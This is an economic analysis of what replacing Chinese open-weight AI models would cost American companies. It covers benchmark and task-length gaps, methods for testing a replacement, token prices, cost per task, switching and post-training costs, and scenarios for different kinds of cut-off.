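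The length of tasks that models can finish gives another measure of ageing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task would take a skilled person and how often a model completes it. Mozilla found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, and that the length of task closed models could finish half the time doubled every 5.5 months. The ratio between closed and open-weight task lengths is then:

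2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model could finish half of all 12-hour tasks, an open-weight model could finish half of all tasks of about 7 hours. After a year without updates, the open-weight model would be 16.4 months behind. It would still handle 7-hour tasks as well as before, but closed models would handle tasks of about 55 hours, about 8 times as long. The gap would grow faster if progress sped up.

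Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours. This conclusion is generous, because a model that fails half the time needs close supervision. But the growing ratio has little practical effect for short tasks that both models almost always complete.

Closed models from two generations show which work ages fastest. The older models in this comparison have not become worse, but Amazon's results show how far their successors have moved ahead:

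| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 83.3 | 87.5 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 69.2 | 71.2 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's coding tasks) | 55.3 | 80.8 | 40.8 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's longest tasks) | 7.3 | 44.9 | 5.7 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 6.3 | 67.9 | 9.0 | 61.2 |

A company that had kept the older model would have given up about four points on tests of professional work, but it would have missed most of what the new model could do on the longest tasks and in science. Some of the small differences may only mean that a test is now too easy to separate good models from better ones, but many business tasks are just as easy.

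Once a model is good enough to copy figures from invoices, sort support messages and summarise meetings, a better one adds little. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter about open-weight models, predicts that companies will increasingly use these models for such repetitive automation. It also argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

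A frozen model is a bigger problem for a company whose customers compare its product with rivals, as buyers of coding tools do. The company can address outdated knowledge by putting current documents into the prompt or post-training the model. Security weaknesses are harder to address, because attackers can keep looking for tricks that work on the model and its developer may never release a corrected version.

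### Testing on a company's own requests

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score in Amazon's DeepSWE results, above Opus 5.5, but it scored little more than a third as much as Opus on Surge AI's test of engineering judgement. A company that picked a replacement using only one of these tests could badly misjudge how well the model does the kind of work the other measures. Both tests are about software, and most businesses need something that neither covers.

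Test conditions also affect the scores. Z.ai's models scored 5% to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that specified the answer's format. Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head of AI, said "None of these benchmarks are real" in Sources' *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet* (2025). He wanted all developers to use the same training data and be tested on questions hidden from them, which doesn't happen now. Even under perfect conditions, an average score on other people's tasks would not predict well how a model performs for a particular company. NVIDIA says in its model card for Kimi K3 that companies need to test the model with data from their own use before they deploy it.

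A small trial by the software developer Bien, in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, found differences between Ergo and Opus 5.5 that a general score leaves out. Bien gave both models the same podcast transcript, in an agent that writes titles, finds links and drafts a summary. Both took about 3.7 minutes, chose the same title and identified the same five people. Opus found 32 working links and Ergo found 20. Opus also followed the example format more closely and prompted for confirmation before including a personal subject, which Ergo included without confirmation.

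Ergo did better at checking its sources. It opened the pages it linked to and found that one start-up's team was joining another company. Bien still preferred Opus for this job, even though it cost three to five times as much. Another user might care more about checked facts than about format. Each model ran only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

A company could replay past requests, as Lindy did. Running a few hundred of them through both the Chinese model and the candidate, with the same tools, would reduce the role of chance. People who don't know which model wrote each answer would then decide whether it was acceptable. Rare but costly cases, such as refund disputes, need extra examples because a random sample may contain hardly any.

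The requests on which both models succeed or both fail don't help to decide which is better. Suppose that in a trial of 200 requests, only Kimi succeeds on 24 and only Ergo succeeds on 12. Kimi is then 6 percentage points ahead, but the 95% margin of error is almost as large:

1.96 × √(24 + 12 − 12² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 5.8 percentage points

The true difference could be from almost nothing to about 12 points. With 800 requests and the same proportions, the margin of error would fall to about 2.9 points, enough to show that Kimi was probably better. Even a large trial can miss what users dislike, as Lindy found with Kimi K2.5, so a limited live release is still necessary.

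The company could run most of this trial before any cut-off, while it can still choose when to switch. If it keeps the requests and the graders' decisions, it can test each new American or European model in the same way and see when one is better for the job than its frozen Chinese model.

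## What losing Chinese models would cost

At the list prices Gordon gives for July 2026, 10 billion output tokens a month would have cost a company $8,700 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $500,000 on Anthropic's Claude Fable. Few companies would replace DeepSeek with Fable, however. By December DeepSeek had raised its prices and several cheap American models had come onto the market, so for much routine work a replacement need not cost more than the Chinese model. Switching would be expensive for a company that had to do it before testing any replacements.

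### List prices in late 2026

All prices are in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is repeated text, which costs less. The last column gives the July price of the same model, or of its predecessor if the name has changed.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Output in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.28 (V4 Flash) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 | 0.87 |
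| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 15.00 (K3) |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.00 | 0.03 | 3.00 | – |
| Meta Muse Ember | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.50 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | – | 10.00 | 30.00 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | – | 20.00 | 25.00 (Opus 4.8) |

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the V4-Pro prices in September, and the V4.1 Flash prices come from Yotta Labs (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens in July.

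The table shows DeepSeek's off-peak prices. DeepSeek charges double on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. American office hours fall outside both periods, but a New York company that leaves agents running overnight pays double between 1 and 5 a.m. local time.

Chinese and American prices have moved closer together since July. DeepSeek more than doubled V4-Pro's output price and raised its cached input price to six times the earlier $0.003625 reported in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026). The price of OpenAI's Sol line fell from $30 to $10 per million output tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro now costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

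### Why the price per token misleads

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Many work through a problem in text before answering, and customers pay for that text as output even if they never see it. In Bien's trial, Ergo used 4,749 output tokens to produce a style review with about 300 visible tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model produced 150 million tokens in the firm's tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. At the same price per token, output from a model with the median count would have cost 42% less.

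Repeated input also affects costs, especially for agents. Cached input costs 3% of the normal input price for Ergo and 10% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some providers also charge for storing text in the cache, and these charges made up half of Bien's bill for Opus. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began including cached input in its cost figures to better reflect what customers pay.

Cost per task takes account of both effects. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.32 for GLM-5.2, $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost $2.75. The next table compares pairs of models and shows how many times as much the first costs as the second:

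| Models compared | By output price | By cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (July) | 57 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (July) | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Ember | 1.2 | 4.3 |

The Ergo comparison uses Amazon's private coding test, on which Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi cost $1.58. The other comparisons use Artificial Analysis's tests. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from 송 (2026), who wrote about those tests for the Korean news site Wikitree.

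The price per token doesn't err in one direction. It makes Kimi look more expensive against Ergo than it is, and less of a bargain against Opus. The most surprising result is in the last row. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.60 per task and scored 33, while Muse Ember cost $0.14 and scored 36. So DeepSeek was no longer the cheapest choice for work of that difficulty, at least with both models at their maximum settings.

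Those settings can change which model is cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists Opus 5 at $1.10 per task on its low setting and K3 at $2.00 on its maximum setting, although Opus presumably also performs worse on the low setting. K3's cost was $0.94 in July on an earlier version of the tests, so figures from different versions can't be ranked together.

Artificial Analysis's figures cover every task a model attempts, including the ones it gets wrong. If an employee has to do the failed tasks, the average cost of getting a task done is:

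c + (1 − p) × h

where c is the model's cost per attempt, p is its success rate and h is the cost of the employee's time on a failed task. On Amazon's test, Ergo succeeded 65.4% of the time at $1.41 per task, and Opus 5.5 succeeded 85.3% of the time. Estimates of how much more Opus costs vary: three to five times as much as Ergo in Bien's trial, but about ten times on Amazon's test, according to The Rundown AI. At Bien's ratios, the two models come out equal when h is between about $14 and $28. At the higher ratio, h would have to be about $64, around half an hour of a well-paid engineer's time. If a failure takes longer than half an hour to put right, Opus is therefore cheaper on any of these figures. For sorting emails, where an employee can correct a mistake in seconds, Ergo is.

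### One company's monthly bill

At late-2026 prices, the company in the earlier example would pay $19,800 for its 10 billion V4-Pro output tokens a month rather than $8,700, because of DeepSeek's own price rise. The last column below shows its total bill, including input. It assumes 15 input tokens for every output token, close to the average on OpenRouter in late 2025, and that four fifths of the input is cached.

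| What the company uses | Output only | Output and input |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $5,000 | $8,500 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $6,000 | $10,900 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $19,800 | $42,200 |
| Ergo | $30,000 | $63,600 |
| Mixture of American models | $32,000 | $61,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $100,000 | $184,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $200,000 | $368,000 |

The mixture sends 60% of the tokens to Muse Ember, 30% to Ergo and 10% to Opus 5.5. Opus accounts for more than 60% of the cost in either column. Moving one more percentage point of the output from Ember to Opus would add $1,950 a month, so a company controls its bill mainly by deciding which requests need Opus. The calculation assumes that Opus's cached input costs a tenth of its normal input price and leaves out charges for storing text in the cache.

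Replacing V4-Pro with Ergo would raise the bill by about half, whether or not input is counted. Replacing it with Muse Ember would cut the bill by about 80%. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Ember as a model for tool calls, coding subtasks, routing, data extraction and long documents, which is much the same work companies give to cheap Chinese models. Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21% of Artificial Analysis's factual questions correctly, compared with 35% for Claude Haiku 5.5, mostly because it often declined to answer. This would matter less to a company that gives the model its own documents than to one that relies on the model's built-in knowledge.

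A company using Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, would cut its output charge from $100,000 to $30,000 by switching to Ergo, if it used the same number of tokens. But on Amazon's test, Ergo cost only about 10% less per task, which suggests that it would need many more tokens or that the rest of the bill would be larger. If that test is a fair guide, the company would save roughly $10,000 on a $100,000 bill. For work that Ergo can't do well, the company would need Opus, and its bill would be 2.8 times as high, based on Artificial Analysis's figures.

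### Testing, prompts and post-training

Companies publish almost nothing about what switching costs them in dollars, so any estimate rests on assumptions. Lindy's gradual release of the new model alone took at least a few weeks. Two engineers working on a switch for six weeks at $5,000 a week each would cost a company $60,000. The tokens for testing are a minor expense. Running 800 tasks through both Kimi and Ergo would cost about $2,400, even if each task were as demanding as Amazon's coding tasks.

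For the example company, $60,000 of engineering work would cost almost as much as six months of the extra output charge for moving from V4-Pro to Ergo. A company a hundredth of its size would pay an extra $102 a month, so the same work would cost as much as 49 years of the extra charge. Small users will test less carefully than Lindy did, and most of their losses will come from employees' time and mistakes that nobody catches.

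Post-training is much more expensive. Harvey used up to 216,000 chip-hours to train its Kimi-based legal model. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour, repeating the run on another model would cost up to about $1.1 million before salaries. That is more than the example company would pay for four years of V4-Pro output. A firm that has post-trained a Chinese model therefore has a reason to keep using it even when a cheaper American model is available.

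Users of Chinese developers' own services already have to change models regularly, so a cut-off would not account for all of this cost. Kimi's *Model Pricing* tells customers to prepare for the retirement of all K2 models by the end of December 2026. In September DeepSeek (2026) retired V4 Flash and announced that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, starting four days after the new prices took effect. According to Yotta Labs, it reversed the V4-Pro plan before that date. Companies that already have to test a new model several times a year would find a cut-off less of a burden if it came with similar notice.

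### If only the Chinese-run services closed

Suppose the example company buys V4-Pro directly from DeepSeek and an order closes that service to Americans. The company could send its requests to another host of the same weights, but probably at a higher price. One host, Doubleword, charges $3.96 per million output tokens for immediate answers, the same as DeepSeek's peak price. CloudPrice lists a US version at $4.80. The company's output charge would rise from $19,800 to between $39,600 and $48,000 in the first month. Work that can wait would cost no more than before, because Doubleword charges $1.98 when it can process requests in batches.

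Users of the cheaper DeepSeek model would be less affected. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists these output prices per million tokens:

| Provider | Output price | Monthly output charge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.60 | $6,000 |
| DeepInfra, before a 30% discount | $0.60 | $6,000 |
| Fireworks AI | $0.66 | $6,600 |
| Baseten | $1.20 | $12,000 |

The company could keep its prompts and any post-training, since the model is the same. It should still repeat its main tests, because Lindy found that the same model could score differently on different hosts. An independently hosted V4-Pro would cost more than Ergo at $30,000, so the company would have a reason to leave V4-Pro altogether once it had tested a replacement.

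These prices depend on the hosts having room for everyone. On Vercel's gateway, more than a third of July's tokens went to Chinese developers' own services. If even part of that traffic moved to American hosts within a few days, those hosts might run out of chips, raise prices or make new customers wait. Companies that already had an account with one of them would be better off.

If China cut off access to a model whose weights had not been published, US companies could not switch to another host. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. If China had cut off access during those 12 days, US companies that had built on the model would have lost it entirely.

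### If only new weights stopped arriving

If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights for new models, companies that refuse to send data to China would miss out on the savings from those models. No one's bill would rise immediately, because American hosts would keep serving the old models. Customers of the Chinese developers' own services could still buy the new ones.

The September release of V4.1 Flash shows how large the missed savings could be. DeepSeek says outside tests put the model ahead of V4-Pro in performance, cost and speed. A company paying Doubleword $39,600 a month for V4-Pro output could therefore switch to V4.1 Flash on Fireworks for $6,600, saving $33,000 a month. If Beijing had blocked the release of the weights, the company would have missed that saving. But Muse Ember appeared two months later at an even lower price. If Ember could do the work, the company would have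 lost two months of savings, or about $66,000.

Later on, the loss would depend on how quickly prices fall elsewhere. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, reports that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls by 10 to 100 times within 6 to 18 months. Even at the slowest rate, tenfold in 18 months, the same level would cost less than half as much after six months. A company that kept its old model could then be paying more than twice the going rate, even if its own bill stayed the same.

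A company that lost access to Chinese models could switch to an American one, so it would lose only the cheaper or better models that Chinese developers would have released before anyone else. For companies using the cheapest models, that loss now looks small. Companies that want the strongest weights they can run themselves would lose about three months' progress, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, and this would matter only for tasks that Ergo can't yet do.

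### If companies had to stop all use

Only Washington could realistically impose this one. An order against existing weights would leave no host to turn to and would make post-trained Chinese models unusable. The example company would need a replacement immediately:

| Response | Monthly output charge | Change from V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, already tested | $5,000 | −$14,800 |
| Ergo, already tested | $30,000 | +$10,200 |
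| Mixture, already tested | $32,000 | +$12,200 |
| Opus 5.5 for everything, as an emergency measure | $200,000 | +$180,200 |

An unprepared company might choose the last option because it already had an Anthropic account and trusted the model. If it then needed six weeks to test a cheaper model, the delay would cost about $250,000, more than four times the assumed price of the testing. Testing beforehand would save most of that, and the company could use the results even if no order came.

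The company could lower its emergency bill by sorting its requests by difficulty. Sending the easiest 80% to Ember and the rest to Opus would cost $44,000 a month. But a company can only do this quickly if it already knows which requests are easy, and one that has sent everything to a single cheap model has never needed to sort them.

A company that had post-trained a Chinese model would also have to pay to post-train a replacement, around $1.1 million for a run the size of Harvey's, and might have no acceptable product until the training finished. Sales lost in those months could easily exceed the cost of computing.

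### Estimates for the whole economy

No one has published an estimate of what losing Chinese models would cost American companies as a whole. The closest is a study by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which covers open models in general. MIT Sloan reports that closed models accounted for nearly 80% of the tokens in their OpenRouter data, although open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run.

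Nagle and Yue calculated that if customers had switched from closed models to open ones wherever the open model was both better and cheaper, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Customers across the whole market would have saved an additional $24.8 billion in 2025.

That figure is a poor measure of the value of Chinese models. It includes open models from Meta, Mistral and others, and it counts savings that customers had not yet made, which a cut-off could not take away. Nagle and Yue also extrapolate to the whole market from OpenRouter, whose customers are unusual. They suggest switching costs, brand loyalty and lack of information as reasons why customers stay with closed models. If moving to an open model costs a company $60,000 in engineers' time, its saving is $60,000 smaller than it appears.

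DeepSeek's revenue allows a rough estimate of the extra cost of replacing its models. The company took in about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, or $121 million at a yearly rate. If American companies paid all of that and the replacements cost 1.5 times as much, as Ergo does compared with V4-Pro, they would pay around $60 million more a year. If the replacements cost 29 times as much, the ratio of Opus 4.8's output price to V4-Pro's in July, they would pay about $3.4 billion more.

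The range is so wide because the cost depends almost entirely on what companies would buy instead. The calculation overstates the American share of DeepSeek's revenue, but it leaves out other Chinese developers, growth since July, and all the Chinese models that American hosts and companies run themselves. It still suggests that the direct cost would be small compared with the American AI market if most companies found cheap replacements.

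### Would American models become more expensive?

Companies that have never used a Chinese model could also pay more if Chinese competition is holding American prices down. On Vercel's gateway in August, the four Chinese laboratories received about $14 of every $100 that customers spent. If their departure let the other developers raise prices by 10%, customers would pay $8.60 more on the remaining $86. A 61% increase in the price of the Chinese models would add the same amount. Even a modest increase in American prices could therefore cost customers more than replacing the Chinese models.

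The timing of some price cuts fits this idea. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July at half the output price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Five weeks later, after cutting prices for its smaller Terra and Luna models, OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). AWS doesn't attribute the cut to Chinese competition. OpenAI promised the lower prices until at least 21 November, but could raise them after that.

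American developers were also undercutting each other before K3 arrived. Around the time of its launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the price of near-frontier intelligence had fallen by a factor of two to three in eight days, mostly because of new American models. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task, less than a third as much as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.21, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, at $0.26, both cost less than GLM-5.2, which had been the cheapest model at its level a week earlier.

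Chinese and American companies probably push each other's prices down. When Moonshot replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro in October, it lowered the output price from $15 to $10, the same price OpenAI was already charging for GPT-6.1 Sol. Better chips and software are also making all models cheaper to run. Nobody can observe an American market without Chinese models, so it's impossible to say how much of the fall in prices since July is due to them.

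Chinese competition should matter least for the best models, because no Chinese developer offers an equivalent. Fable's output price in July was more than three times K3's, and customers who needed Fable paid it. Interconnects predicts that the leading laboratories will become an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open models form a separate economy with many sellers sharing the revenue. If so, a Chinese withdrawal would have little effect on prices for the best models, which a few companies already set. The effect would be greatest in the middle of the market, where Kimi and GLM compete with Sol and Opus.

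American companies now compete with each other on price at the bottom of the market. Muse Ember, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna all cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, less than DeepSeek charges. None of the three suppliers could raise its price much without losing customers to the other two, so keeping prices low no longer depends on Chinese models, though they may have helped bring prices down.

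Amazon entered the market partly because of Chinese models. Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer at its cloud division, said the company saw a gap for a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). Without Chinese rivals, Amazon might invest less in a successor to Ergo. But it would still have a reason to release weights, because it can give a model away and earn money by running it for customers.

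Ergo limits future price rises better than a cheap closed model does. Meta could raise Muse Ember's price or retire the model, as DeepSeek has done with its own. But Amazon can't take back the Ergo weights that other companies have already downloaded. Two days after Ergo's release, nine providers were selling access, with prices starting at $0.90 for input and $2.70 for output, according to *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The larger hosts need Amazon's agreement, though, and Amazon could ask for more money when those agreements come up for renewal. A company with enough hardware of its own could avoid that by running Ergo itself.
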